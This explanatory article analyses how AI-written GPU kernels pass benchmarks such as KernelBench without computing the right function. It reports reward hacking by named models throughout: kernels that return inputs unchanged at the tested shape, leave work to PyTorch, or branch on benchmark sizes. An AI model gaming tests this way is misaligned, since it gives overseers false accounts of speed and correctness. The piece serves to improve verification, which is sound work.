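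The kernel's wrong index looks more like an ordinary bug that the average concealed, although Zhang and colleagues class the kernel as a genuine hack. The speed comes mostly from fusion, which a kernel with the correct index could also use. The reference writes intermediate tables of a billion numbers to memory, and the kernel avoids that by keeping a running total.

The average is so stable that, at a tolerance of 0.01, a kernel could also pass by returning the number 1 without reading its inputs. The correct loss typically differs from 1 by 0.003, almost entirely because the numbers of +1s and −1s are slightly unequal, and the check allows a difference of about 0.02.

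### Problems with a constant answer

For three of KernelBench's two hundred simpler problems, the correct answer is zero every time. All three are at level 2, the level for short sequences of operations, and Zhang and colleagues show why each one collapses:

- Problem 80 multiplies matrices, takes the maximum of each row, and subtracts the mean of what is left. Only one number per row is left, so the mean is that number and the difference is zero. The last step, an activation function called GELU, turns zero into zero.
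- Problem 83 runs a convolution and a normalisation, replaces every positive number with zero, and then forces the results into the range from 0 to 1. Only zero survives both steps.
- Problem 23 runs a convolution, then a group normalisation, which shifts each group of values so that its mean is zero, and then asks for the overall mean.

GPT-5.5 recognised all three and returned zeros, for reported speedups of 34×, 235× and 71× respectively. These outputs are correct, so they would also pass a stricter comparison or a test on fresh inputs. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that language models took the shortcut on problem 80 so often that the researchers dropped the problem, although it describes the shortcut as arguably a valid optimisation. That seems right, because replacing a diagonal matrix product with row-by-row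 scaling is the same kind of change, and people generally count that as good engineering. The fault is in the task, which rewards a kernel for leaving out a matrix multiplication that doesn't affect the output.

Problem 23 is slightly less clear-cut. PyTorch's group normalisation ends by multiplying each channel by a learned weight and adding a learned shift, which start at 1 and 0. KernelBench never trains its layers, so the answer stays at zero in the benchmark. In a trained network the answer generally would not be zero, so a kernel that returned zeros would be wrong.

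A constant answer can also be nonzero. In another level-2 problem, from the first release of KernelBench, the reference averaged a convolution's output over its channels and then applied softmax across the one remaining channel. Softmax of a single number is always 1. Lange and colleagues print a kernel for this task that ran 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. Its source code contains the full nested loops for the convolution and the average, so a reviewer who skimmed it would see a convolution. But the kernel discards the loops' result and writes tanh(1) times a scaling factor into every position. A compiler can delete loops whose result is unused, which probably explains the speed.

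To see how common such tasks are, Zhang and colleagues ran the reference for all 250 problems with three random seeds under each of four input distributions. Only problems 23, 80 and 83 gave a constant output throughout. With the standard inputs alone, they also flagged some deep, untrained networks whose outputs barely rose above fp32 rounding noise. Those outputs changed when the inputs were larger, smaller or negative, so they are not mathematically constant, but a kernel tested only on standard inputs could treat them as constant.

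Other problems allow large savings even though their answer isn't constant. Problem 44 averages the output of a convolution over every position. That average depends only on the sum of the inputs and the sum of the filter weights, so a kernel can compute the two sums and multiply them. Zhang and colleagues kept the problem in the benchmark, along with two similar problems on which the best kernels achieve speedups of more than 10×.

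Zhang and colleagues were less lenient about GPT-5.5's kernel for a running-product problem, which they count as a hack. Each row holds 32,768 numbers between 0 and 1, so the product keeps shrinking and, within about 150 steps, becomes too small for fp32 and rounds to zero. The kernel fills the output with zeros in advance and stops multiplying as soon as a row's product reaches zero, which skips more than 99% of the multiplications and gives a 4.3× speedup. It would also work on finite inputs of 1 or more, contrary to what one of the two AI judges claimed, because it keeps multiplying until the product is zero, and zero times any finite number is zero. As the other judge noted, the results differ only if an infinity or a NaN (the code for an undefined result) comes later in the row. This departs from PyTorch's behaviour, but much less than a softmax whose rows sum to 384.

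### Repairing the tasks

One remedy is to remove uninformative tasks. METR, a non-profit that measures the capabilities of AI systems, did this in February 2025, the month the KernelBench paper appeared. In *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, METR reports removing tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, tasks whose outputs hardly changed from one random seed to the next, and tasks whose outputs were too uniform along a dimension of the tensor. This removed 45 of the 250 tasks (43 according to the Stanford group's later notes). They included tasks like mean(softmax(x)), which is 1/n for any row of n numbers, and relu(x − 2), which is zero for every x below 2. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the same two examples of functions that random inputs between 0 and 1 cannot test.

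METR fixed the tests for some of the loss functions by drawing inputs with a different variance each time, so that the correct answer changed between draws. This catches a kernel that returns a constant, but it would not catch the wrong-axis hinge kernel, which reads all the data and whose output would stay as close to the changing average as before.

Lange and colleagues added a rule to METR's by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick out tasks with a needlessly inefficient reference. *KernelFoundry* (2026), which describes another kernel-writing system, uses the resulting task set but disputes two of the rules. It reports no problems with kernels for tasks that failed the uniformity rule, and reports that some of Claude's judgments were wrong on closer inspection. Without those two rules, 223 tasks would remain.

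Filtering out every uninformative task would remove some realistic ones. Language models apply softmax across their whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 entries, so a benchmark without long softmax rows would leave out an operation that people want to speed up. For KernelBench v0.1, Scaling Intelligence Lab therefore replaced only the tasks that it couldn't fix. It substituted new operations for a product reduction and a cosine-similarity loss. It corrected other loss functions that scaled their results down to almost zero, and it reordered level-2 sequences whose steps cancelled out, including softmaxes that came after a global mean and produced only 1s. According to the notes, every task should now give outputs that vary with the input and lie within the range the tolerances assume.

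The later results show that this was too optimistic. Problems 23 and 80, which Lange and colleagues had flagged in the original version, still gave constant zeros when Zhang and colleagues tested the benchmark in 2026. The release may even have created a new case, L2 normalisation. Many of the original problems finished within microseconds, so the fixed time needed to start a kernel dominated the measurement, and the Stanford group enlarged the tensors to get meaningful timings. L2 normalisation had outputs outside the ±0.01 band in the original version, but its largest output is now 0.0068. The larger tensors are the likely reason, since these outputs shrink as the square root of the number of elements grows.

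Agarwal and colleagues left the four problems out of all their pass rates, which cover 56 problems instead of 60. They then made a similar mistake in the first draft of their own benchmark, DLRM-Bench, which has 12 problems based on recommender systems, the models used to choose which products or videos to show a user. The starting values for one problem were so small that its largest output was 0.0125, against a tolerance of 0.01. A kernel that returned only zeros would have narrowly failed, but one that returned a fifth of the correct value everywhere would have passed. After the researchers rescaled the starting values, the largest output of every problem was at least 38.9 times the tolerance.

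## How can a kernel match the reference only on the inputs that are tested?

A kernel can do real arithmetic on every element and still compute the wrong function, as long as the wrong function agrees with the right one over the range of the test inputs. The activation function GELU makes a convenient worked example. It multiplies each input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal random number falls below x:

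GELU(x) = x Φ(x)

Φ has no simple formula, so suppose that a kernel replaces GELU with the first three terms of its power series:

0.5x + 0.3989x² − 0.0665x⁴

At x = 1, GELU is 0.8413 and the polynomial gives 0.8324. That error of 0.0089 is the largest between 0 and 1. KernelBench's original tolerance, with atol and rtol both at 0.01, allows an error of 0.0184 at x = 1, so the kernel passes on any inputs between 0 and 1. But at x = 3, GELU is 3.00 and the polynomial gives −0.30.

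Tightening the tolerance doesn't help much. Adding the next term of the series, 0.00997x⁶, lets the polynomial pass at a tolerance of 0.001, and adding one more, −0.00119x⁸, lets it pass at 0.0001. At x = 3, these longer polynomials give about 7.0 and −0.8, which are no closer to the right answer than the original polynomial's result.

A cosine similarity check accepts even larger errors. If the kernel drops the x⁴ term, allclose rejects it, because the error exceeds the tolerance for every input above about 0.71. But on inputs between 0 and 1, the cosine similarity between the kernel's output and the reference is 0.9998. Even a kernel that returns x unchanged scores 0.997. The table compares the three versions on inputs between 0 and 1 and on standard normal inputs, with an allclose tolerance of 0.01.

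| Kernel returns | allclose, inputs 0 to 1 | Cosine, inputs 0 to 1 | Share of normal inputs outside tolerance | Cosine, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5x + 0.3989x² − 0.0665x⁴ | pass | above 0.9999 | 27% | 0.80 |
| 0.5x + 0.3989x² | fail | 0.9998 | 50% | 0.955 |
| x | fail | 0.997 | 97% | 0.77 |

On normal inputs, allclose rejects all three versions, and so does a cosine similarity threshold of 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 would still accept the two-term version, although half its outputs are outside tolerance.

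This example is invented. The polynomial would gain little speed, because when a GPU computes GELU, it spends most of its time moving numbers to and from memory. The kernels that language models have actually written save time by skipping more of the work.

### Shortcuts that the test inputs conceal

The clearest case is GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel, which returns its input unchanged when the shape matches the test. The tensor holds 1.6 billion fp32 numbers, and reading them and writing the results takes at least 2.7 milliseconds on the H200 chips that Zhang and colleagues used. If PyTorch runs near that limit, the kernel's 374× speedup means it finished in about 7 microseconds, which is enough time to check the shape and return the same tensor but not to read it.

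When the shape is anything other than 4096 × 393,216, the code calls an ordinary ReLU kernel, which handles negative numbers correctly. The submission avoids this correct kernel only at the shape that the benchmark times, so testing it at other shapes would find nothing wrong. Testing it with negative numbers at the benchmark's shape does reveal the error. When Zhang and colleagues negated the test inputs, they measured errors of up to 1.0, because the submission returned values near −1 where ReLU gives 0.

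Other shortcuts need much less ordinary inputs to expose them. Only an infinity or a NaN can expose GPT-5.5's running-product kernel, for instance.

Gemini 3 Flash took a shortcut in its kernel for NetVLAD, a network layer that summarises a set of feature vectors. For each of 32 cluster centres, the layer adds up the differences between the features and the centre, which gives a vector of 512 numbers. It scales each of the 32 vectors to length 1, joins them into one long vector, and scales that to length 1 as well. The kernel divides the long vector by √32 instead of calculating its length.

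By Pythagoras, concatenating 32 vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length exactly √32, so the constant is right unless one of the vectors is zero or nearly zero. If one is zero, the correct divisor is √31, and the kernel's outputs are 1.6% too small. A typical output is about 0.008, so the error is about 0.0001, an eighth of the absolute tolerance that Zhang and colleagues use. The kernel is closer to a valid simplification that neglects one edge case, although they class it as a genuine hack. Its speedup was only 1.1×.

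Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a kernel for an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward. The reference starts the memory at random values, but the kernel starts it at zero. By the end of the 512-step test sequence, this difference has no noticeable effect on the output. An LSTM multiplies its memory by a "forget" factor at every step. In an untrained network this factor is around 0.5, so after 512 steps only about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of the starting value remains. If the network had learned a factor of 0.99, 0.6% would remain, and a shorter sequence would leave more. The kernel ran 1.02 times as fast as PyTorch, so if this is a hack, it gained almost no speed.

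Each of these kernels omits a step whose absence doesn't show on the test data, but the cases otherwise have little in common. ReLU without its negative branch is useless in a real network, while the running product and NetVLAD kernels would give right answers on nearly any data a user is likely to have.

### Ordinary mistakes that the test inputs conceal

Some kernels do all the work and get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a GPT-5.5 kernel for a level-2 problem that ends in group normalisation, which after centring each group also divides it by its standard deviation. The careful way to compute a variance is to find the mean first and then average the squared differences from it, which takes two passes over the data. The kernel makes a single pass and uses an equivalent formula:

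variance = mean of x² − (mean of x)²

The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but in floating point the one-pass formula subtracts two numbers that can be large and nearly equal. For example, a group of two values, 10,000 and 10,001, has a variance of 0.25. The mean of their squares is about 100 million, and fp32 numbers of that size are 8 apart, so the subtraction can return 0, 8 or −8 but never 0.25. If the result is negative, the kernel gets a NaN when it takes the square root.

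The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, but 0.236 on inputs three times as large and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the two larger errors to the one-pass formula, but that explanation looks incomplete, and a second fault may have contributed. Multiplying every value in a group by 3 multiplies both terms in the formula by 9, so their ratio doesn't change. The relative error in the variance is roughly fp32's rounding error times the square of the ratio of mean to spread. An output error of 0.236 would require a group's mean to be something like a thousand times its spread. The activation function before the normalisation alters the proportions a little, but the paper doesn't show that any group comes close to that ratio. GPT-5.5 also used the formula in another kernel, which the paper presents as a genuine speedup.

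*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) describes a mistake that is easier to trace, in a kernel from Sakana AI's archive of generated kernels. The task runs a convolution, takes the minimum over 16 channels, sums each column of 64 results, applies GELU and adds a bias. To sum a column, the kernel's threads hold partial totals and are meant to combine them in pairs until one remains. The loop stops one step early, so the result covers only half of the column.

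GELU hides the missing half because its output is close to zero for all inputs below about −3. With KernelBench's inputs, the minimum over 16 channels is nearly always negative, so even half a column adds up to somewhere between −10 and −4. The error would exceed the tolerance of 0.01 only if the half-sum rose above about −2.7. In a simulation of 400,000 outputs, Biberstein and colleagues found no half-sum above −3.7 and no error larger than 0.0005.

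The correct output on this task is therefore almost exactly the bias. A kernel could skip the convolution, the minimum and the sum, return only the bias, and pass at a tolerance of 0.01. The kernel in the archive does nearly all the heavy computation and omits only one step of a short loop, so the omission looks accidental. A programmer who forgot that step would also see the kernel pass the test.

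### Testing on four input distributions

The test that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps KernelBench's inputs and shapes and adds three transformed copies of the inputs:

| Inputs | Values, if the originals lie between 0 and 1 | What the test is for |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 1 | the standard check |
| × 3 | 0 to 3 | overflow, and errors that build up in long sums |
| × 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | underflow, and division by very small variances |
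| × −1 | −1 to 0 | branches that depend on the sign |

The transformations apply only to floating-point tensors and leave zeros as zeros, so a triangular matrix stays triangular. A kernel must match the reference on all four distributions. Zhang and colleagues time it only on the original inputs, so speedups stay comparable with other KernelBench results. They drop any test on which the reference crashes or returns infinity or NaN, which removed 2 of the 1,000 combinations of problem and distribution.

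Seven language models wrote five kernels for each problem. Zhang and colleagues count a problem as affected if at least one kernel passed on the standard inputs and failed on the extended test. They found 35 affected problems out of 250, or 14%: 26 of the 100 single-operation problems, 7 of the 100 short sequences and 2 of the 50 full networks. The single-operation problems include activation functions and similar operations, which offer the easiest shortcuts. These figures don't give the share of kernels that were wrong, since one bad kernel is enough to mark a problem. They also include accidental numerical errors as well as shortcuts.

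Negation exposed the most failures, for every language model and at every level. Only about 30% of the failures it caught also showed up on the larger or smaller inputs. But negation would not catch the GELU polynomial. Subtracting 0.5x from either GELU or the polynomial gives a function with the same value at x and −x, so the error at −1 is 0.0089, the same as at 1. Tripling the inputs catches this error. It would also expose a kernel that skipped Hardtanh, which clips numbers to the range from −1 to 1 and therefore leaves both the original and the negated inputs unchanged.

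The extended test lowered the reported speedups most on single operations, where GPT-5.5's average over ordinary fp32 PyTorch fell from 1.37× to 1.17×. Zhang and colleagues use a geometric mean, so one result of 374× among a hundred multiplies the average by 374^(1/100), or about 1.06. The ReLU kernel alone could account for more than a third of the drop if GPT-5.5's next-best ReLU kernel was about as fast as PyTorch.

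For short sequences of operations, the effect was small. Letting PyTorch use TF32 had already lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67× to 0.88×, and it then fell only to 0.85×. The overall drop from 1.43× to 0.88×, which the paper reports as its main result, therefore comes mostly from a fairer baseline. The share of problems solved also barely fell. GPT-5.5 still solved 99% of the single-operation problems, because a problem counts as solved if one of five kernels is correct.

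### What four distributions miss

All four versions of a test tensor have the same pattern, so if the original numbers are all positive, each version is entirely positive or entirely negative. A ReLU kernel could check only the first number, return the input if that number is positive and zeros if it is negative, and pass all four tests. A polynomial with enough terms to approximate GELU between −3 and 3 would also pass, but it would be useless at 10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could anticipate fixed transformations, and that the danger grows if the model gets several attempts and feedback on which distribution it failed on.

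Negation can also cancel out when an operation multiplies two input tensors, because (−A)(−B) = AB. For a plain matrix product of two inputs, the negated test therefore repeats the original one. The same is true of the hinge-loss problem, which multiplies predictions by targets and stores both as floating-point numbers.

Wang and colleagues chose inputs for KernelBenchX that avoid some of these gaps. Their ordinary mode draws values from a standard normal distribution, so each tensor has both positive and negative values, and about a third of them are below -1 or above 1. These inputs would immediately expose the ReLU shortcut, its one-number variant and the short GELU polynomial.

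The benchmark's second mode, which multiplies rare inputs by 50, tests for overflow better than tripling does. A softmax kernel usually subtracts each row's largest value before taking exponentials, to prevent overflow. A kernel that skips this step still can't overflow in fp32 when its inputs are no larger than 3, because no exponential exceeds e³, about 20. An exponential overflows fp32 when its input exceeds about 88.7. In the second mode, about a thousand of a million normally distributed inputs become outliers, and about 38 of those exceed that limit. The kernel then returns infinities or NaNs where a correct one returns ordinary fractions.

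In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) used even more extreme inputs than these outliers. They took AI-written kernels that another system had already accepted and ran them on zeros, on values around a million and a millionth, and on numbers so small that fp32 can barely represent them. Of the kernels to which the test applied, 608 (23.6%) failed. One of these, for RMSNorm (a normalisation that divides by the root mean square), returned a NaN for an input of a million. Shah and Shrestha also used a far tighter tolerance than KernelBench's, so the extreme values are only part of the reason for the high failure rate.

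Infinities and NaNs are harder to use as test inputs. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared seven ways of choosing inputs on ten kernels with planted bugs and sixteen correct ones. Inputs that included extreme and non-finite values exposed the bugs in 99% of runs, but they also led the checker to reject the correct kernels in 94% of runs. This happened because the checker treated any NaN in the output as a failure, even if the reference returned the same NaN. A comparison that accepts matching NaNs would avoid most of these false rejections, though Sarkar did not rerun the experiment with one.

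Zhang and colleagues did not test on non-finite values, so they could not expose the running-product kernel. They write that the product shrinks to zero under all four distributions, but at triple scale it grows. The geometric mean of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 3 is 3/e, about 1.10, so the product grows by about 10% per factor and overflows fp32 after roughly 900 of a row's 32,768 factors. A footnote in the same paper supports this arithmetic, as it lists the tripled version of this problem as one of the two tests that the researchers dropped. The kernel was therefore tested only on the other three distributions, and it passed.

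The NetVLAD and LSTM kernels passed because scaling the inputs changes neither the number of clusters nor the length of the sequence. Only a source code review by two language models identified these kernels, along with the running-product and hinge-loss ones. Zhang and colleagues then asked for new kernels without showing the test inputs, the exact dimensions or the distribution, and report that the new versions no longer took the shortcuts. This is weak evidence that hiding the inputs helps, since the four problems were chosen because an earlier attempt had gone wrong, and a second try alone would probably have brought some improvement. The researchers did not repeat this for the whole benchmark because they had to write descriptions of the tensor shapes by hand for each problem.

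### Is a kernel wrong if it works at only one shape?

Zhang and colleagues vary the input values but deliberately keep the shapes fixed, arguing that fast GPU code depends on knowing the dimensions in advance. In a GPT-5.5 kernel for a sequence that ends in a sum over 64 channels, a single thread loops over the channels, and the number 64 is written into the code. The compiler can therefore replace the loop with 64 separate steps and keep intermediate values in registers, the chip's fastest storage. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. If the number of channels were known only at run time, the compiler would have to allow for any number, and much of the gain could disappear. On this view, testing other shapes would penalise the technique that makes handwritten kernels faster than general libraries, whereas returning ReLU's input unchanged has no engineering justification.

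Widely used software specialises in a similar way. Biberstein and colleagues point out that JAX, a machine-learning framework from Google, and PyTorch's compiler both record a program for particular input shapes. JAX reuses a recording for every later input of the same shape. This precedent only partly justifies specialised kernels, because JAX and PyTorch's compiler keep track of the shape each recording is for, while a kernel with a fixed loop bound may not check the shape of its input.

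Another GPT-5.5 kernel implements a vision transformer whose embedding dimension, the length of the vectors it works on, is 128 in the test but 512 by default in the reference class. The kernel adds up at most 128 products for each output, so at the default setting it would leave out three quarters of every sum without raising an error. Zhang and colleagues still count it as a legitimate optimisation because it is correct for the configuration in the task.

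Shah and Shrestha take the opposite view. They treat each kernel as a drop-in replacement for a PyTorch module that works at many shapes. When they changed the batch size, length or width, 420 of the accepted kernels failed, which was 18.1% of those the test applied to. In a smaller sample from Sakana AI's archive, 37 of 213 failed at new shapes, while only one gave wrong values on varied inputs at a shape it supported. They don't count a failure against a kernel if the reference also rejects that shape, as happened with six of the seven kernels they wrote themselves. They also left shape failures out of their strictest count of broken kernels.

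Sarkar's planted bugs show why testing only one convenient shape is unwise, even if nobody plans to use another. Two of the buggy softmax kernels count the padding in a partly filled last block towards the row's total, as the averaging kernel in KernelBenchX did. At widths of 128, 256 and 512, the rows fill their blocks exactly, so there is no padding and neither bug showed. At widths of 1, 3 and 7, the test caught one bug in every run and the other in 62% of runs. The kernels contain code for partly filled blocks and that code is wrong, so no programmer would defend the bugs as specialisation.

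Testing only small shapes can also miss bugs. An attention kernel that omitted the division by √D, where D is the length of the vectors it compares, failed in only 25% of runs at small sizes, against 50% with a mixture of sizes. The missing factor is 1 when D is 1, so a very small test can hide the bug, just as a round number hides the padding error. Sarkar planted all these bugs by hand, so they provide good evidence about what each test can find but none about how often language models make such mistakes.

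Varying the input shapes and varying the input values find different faults, so neither test can replace the other. The ReLU kernel passes at every shape except the tested one, and even there it passes if the inputs are positive. The padding bug goes undetected at a convenient width, whatever the values. Requiring a kernel to check its assumptions would settle much of the dispute. A specialised kernel can compare the input's shape with the one it was written for and, if they differ, raise an error or call a general version. The comparison takes almost no time, so the kernel stays fast. Without that check, the vision-transformer kernel is fast and correct in the benchmark but silently gives wrong answers at the reference's default setting.

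## Why do training and search arrive at such kernels, and is it deliberate?

Developers of kernel-writing systems use a language model to produce many candidates, then discard those that the check rejects and keep the fastest of the rest. A wrong kernel that passes the check does little damage if it is slow, because a faster correct kernel replaces it. But a correct kernel has to read its inputs, do the arithmetic and write its outputs, and the hardware sets a minimum time for that work. A kernel that skips some of the work can take less than the minimum time, so choosing the fastest accepted kernel tends to select wrong kernels that the check failed to reject.

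Suppose that 2% of the accepted kernels for a task are false accepts that run faster than any correct kernel. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the best of n accepted kernels is wrong is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

which is about 10% for the best of 5 and 64% for the best of 50. The check makes mistakes at the same rate in both cases, and only the number of attempts differs. A check that let through a tenth as many would bring the figure for the best of 50 down to about 10%, but a search with 500 attempts would push it back up to 63%.

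Real attempts aren't independent. A language model that misreads a task once will often misread it again, so false accepts probably cluster on some tasks and affect fewer tasks than the formula suggests. Some false accepts are also slow, like the LSTM kernel that gained only 2%. But many systems start further attempts from the current best kernel, which makes the problem worse in a way the formula leaves out. Once a kernel that skips work becomes the current best, correct kernels can't displace it, and new versions can inherit the missing step.

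A language model can write wrong kernels that pass the test without aiming at the test. Some can be ordinary mistakes, like the convolution kernel that summed only half of each column. Agarwal and colleagues got their two softmax kernels by sampling at a temperature of 0.8 (a setting that makes the model's choice of words moderately random), with no optimisation pressure. Search makes such mistakes more common among the kernels it selects, but doesn't change how often the model makes them. Reinforcement learning does change how often, because it adjusts the model to write more of whatever scored well.

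### Evidence from long searches

The largest of these searches, *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran over a thousand agent sessions at once, all using Claude Opus 5.5. The agents wrote kernels for the 235 problems of SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark that scores a kernel by how close it comes to the hardware's speed limit. Nobody prompted the agents to cheat, but they produced reward hacks, and the Amazon team added checks during the search.

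Two of the fragile kernels in the paper had numerical problems with fp16. The first computed the backward pass of an fp32 attention block. It did some of its matrix products in fp16 and was the fastest kernel early in the search, running 5.73 times as fast as the baseline. It passed every official test but failed on other shapes because its rounding error grew with the length of the sums. More precise arithmetic cut the speedup to 4.26× and then 4.17×. The search continued from the corrected kernel and eventually reached 15.20×, so the correction did not prevent a much larger speedup. The second kernel, written for a different problem, passed at every shape but overflowed fp16 on extreme inputs. Dropping it reduced the best speedup for that problem from 1.62× to about 0.48×, which is slower than the baseline.

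The system automatically retested about 95% of the kernels that became a problem's new best, using extra shapes and extreme values, and 1.8% of those retested failed. This rate covers only new bests, in a search that dropped each failure once it was found, whereas the 2% in the example above covers all accepted kernels. If each new best carried an independent 1.8% risk of being fragile, a search without the retest would more likely than not adopt a fragile kernel within 39 new bests.

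*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues that they reprint in *SpecBench* (2026), measured how the problem grows with the length of the search. The study gave 43 KernelBench tasks to agents that improved their code over 100 steps and saw only how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernel into a complete model and measured how fast that model trained. They counted a reward hack if the kernel was faster on its own but the model trained no faster, or if the test in the complete model failed altogether.

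By this definition, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked 84.0% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Pro 81.0% and GPT-5.1-Codex 70.5%. Across all versions of the agent, the rate was 73.8%. The gap between the share of tasks with a better visible score and the share with faster training grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These rates can include kernels that give correct outputs. If an activation function takes up 1% of training time, a correct kernel that halves it saves only 0.5%, which can easily disappear in timing noise. That kernel would count as a hack, as would one that gives the right outputs but is useless for training because it has no code for gradients. The gap could also widen simply because more tasks reach a visible speedup as the search goes on. Still, the study supports the selection argument's prediction that the visible score becomes a worse guide to real gains as agents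 spend longer improving it.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Its agents rewrote the software around them, and a numeric grade determined which versions were kept. Later agents hacked less often than earlier ones on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training setting. The grade included no kernel tasks, however, so selection never favoured kernels that fooled a check. The result suggests that agents can improve in general without hacking more, but it does not show what happens when kernels are selected for speed. The paper does not identify which changes reduced the hacking.

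### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several kernels for a task, the harness scores them, and the training algorithm makes the better-scoring text more likely in future. An early example is Kevin, a model that researchers from Stanford and the company Cognition AI trained on 180 KernelBench tasks. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, gave a wrong kernel a score of 0 and an accepted kernel a score of

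0.3 + speedup

Baronio and colleagues first tried a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. It often called PyTorch instead of writing a kernel, wrapped a broken kernel in code that fell back on PyTorch after an error, or inherited the reference's method. They attribute these hacks to the difficulty of the tasks. When a model can't write a correct kernel, a hack may be the only attempt that receives any reward.

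The training algorithm makes this worse, because it compares each score with the others for the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

The larger an attempt's advantage, the more strongly training reinforces it. Suppose that one of 16 attempts calls PyTorch and scores 1.3, while the other 15 score 0. The average is 0.08 and the standard deviation is 0.31, so the hack's advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the 16 attempts had scored 1.3, each would have had an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a hack most strongly when the model can hardly do the task. In 30 programming tasks unrelated to KernelBench, Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests.

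The same formula shows how a fast false accept would affect the training of a capable model. Suppose that 15 attempts are correct and score 1.3, while one is a false accept that skips most of the work, runs 100 times as fast as PyTorch and scores 100.3. The false accept again gets an advantage of about 3.9, and the correct kernels each get −0.26 because they score below the average. Training therefore makes correct kernels less likely.

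Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters and gave a score of 0 to any submission that used PyTorch's neural-network functions or contained a fallback. They adopted this rule partly because even the stronger model had tended to write kernels only for simple steps such as ReLU and leave the compute-heavy convolutions to PyTorch. They also fixed the harness bug that let a kernel read the reference's answer from leftover memory.

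Later work shows how much such shortcuts can inflate a score. In *TritonRL*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write kernels in Triton. They required each submission to contain a Triton kernel, call it, and use it for the main computation. A program checked the source code, and a second language model judged whether the kernel performed that computation. The table shows the share of KernelBench tasks for which at least one of ten attempts counted as correct, with and without this requirement.

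| Model | Single operations, without | Single operations, with | Short sequences, without | Short sequences, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before any kernel training | 25% | 23% | 56% | 0% |
| AutoTriton, an earlier kernel-writing model | 87% | 57% | 94% | 1% |
| TritonRL, first trained on DeepSeek-R1's examples | 81% | 78% | 77% | 23% |
| TritonRL, first trained on GPT-OSS 120B's examples | 78% | 76% | 30% | 23% |

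Woo and colleagues stress the small drop for their model on single operations. On short sequences, however, the version that started from DeepSeek-R1's examples falls from 77% to 23%, so training with the requirement did not remove the habit of leaving work to PyTorch. Their reinforcement learning used only single-operation tasks. The habit existed before reinforcement learning, since Qwen3-8B already left much of the work in short sequences to PyTorch. The model KernelLLM also wrote more invalid kernels after training than before, although its developers trained it only to imitate examples.

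AutoTriton's developers gave no reward to code that lacked Triton's kernel marker, but the model still sometimes wrote a marked kernel and never called it. *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts such cases at about 10% of the model's output on single operations. This doesn't contradict the 30-point drop in the table, because that figure counts tasks solved in ten attempts and uses a broader definition of an invalid kernel. The paper also shows a submission that skips the real computation when PyTorch is in training mode, its default setting. The paper's harness therefore records which Triton kernels run and rejects a submission that runs none.

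TritonRL and Dr. Kernel also cap the speedup used in the reward, at 2× and 3× respectively. The stated reason is to keep training stable, but the cap also reduces the reward for an incorrect kernel that passes the checks with an extreme speedup. Under TritonRL's cap, the 374× ReLU kernel would get no more reward than a correct kernel with a 2× speedup. It would still get more than a correct kernel with a more typical speedup of 1.1×.

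Most of the hacks in these three papers call PyTorch to do the computation or include a kernel that is never used. Woo and colleagues mention hard-coded constants, but none of the papers measures whether training makes near-miss implementations more common. It probably does, since the reward is the same for any kernel the check accepts. Rules against PyTorch calls block the easiest shortcut but don't prevent near-miss implementations.

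### Kernels written for the tested sizes

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) gives clearer evidence that models tailor kernels to the tests. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote Apple-chip kernels for 10 scientific and 12 cryptographic tasks. Each search lasted 10 to 15 rounds. In each round, the model received the best kernel so far and the latest test results, then proposed a new version, which replaced the old one if it scored higher. The tests covered a few configurations, such as particular sizes or settings. After the search, Gallego ran the best kernel on a configuration that the search had not used.

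In 53 searches, the winning kernel beat the starting kernel by at least 5% on the tested configurations. In 16 of them (30%), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. Only two of those 16 kernels gave wrong output. Of the other 14, which lost only the speedup, nine had code tuned to the tested configurations, three used a strategy that suited the tested data or sizes, and two had no room to improve because the hardware was already at its limit.

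One of the two wrong kernels, with a speedup of 36.5×, contained a constant that was off by 5 parts in 2³³ (about 8.6 billion). Only the held-out configuration used that constant. The cryptographic tasks require exact integer answers, so changing the tolerance could not have exposed the error on the tested configurations.

The models' explanations show that they knew what the tests covered. In one cryptographic task, a parameter d was 2 in every tested configuration. Opus 4.7 added a fast branch for d = 2 and called it "the benchmark case". Its kernel was 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on the tests, but slightly slower at d = 3. The instructions prohibited fixing such values at compile time. This kernel met that rule because it read d at run time and then branched on it. GPT-5.5 justified a similar branch by noting that "the benchmark sizes are already known".

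The descriptions of three tasks accidentally named the held-out configuration, and in four searches the model wrote a special branch for it. Gallego repeated the searches with that information removed, and all four branches disappeared. In one of these searches, GPT-5.5's result on the held-out configuration fell from 2.31× to 0.68×. This is good evidence that models use information about a test when it appears in the prompt. The prompt isn't their only source, though, because one model prepared for a held-out setting that it could have known from a public standard.

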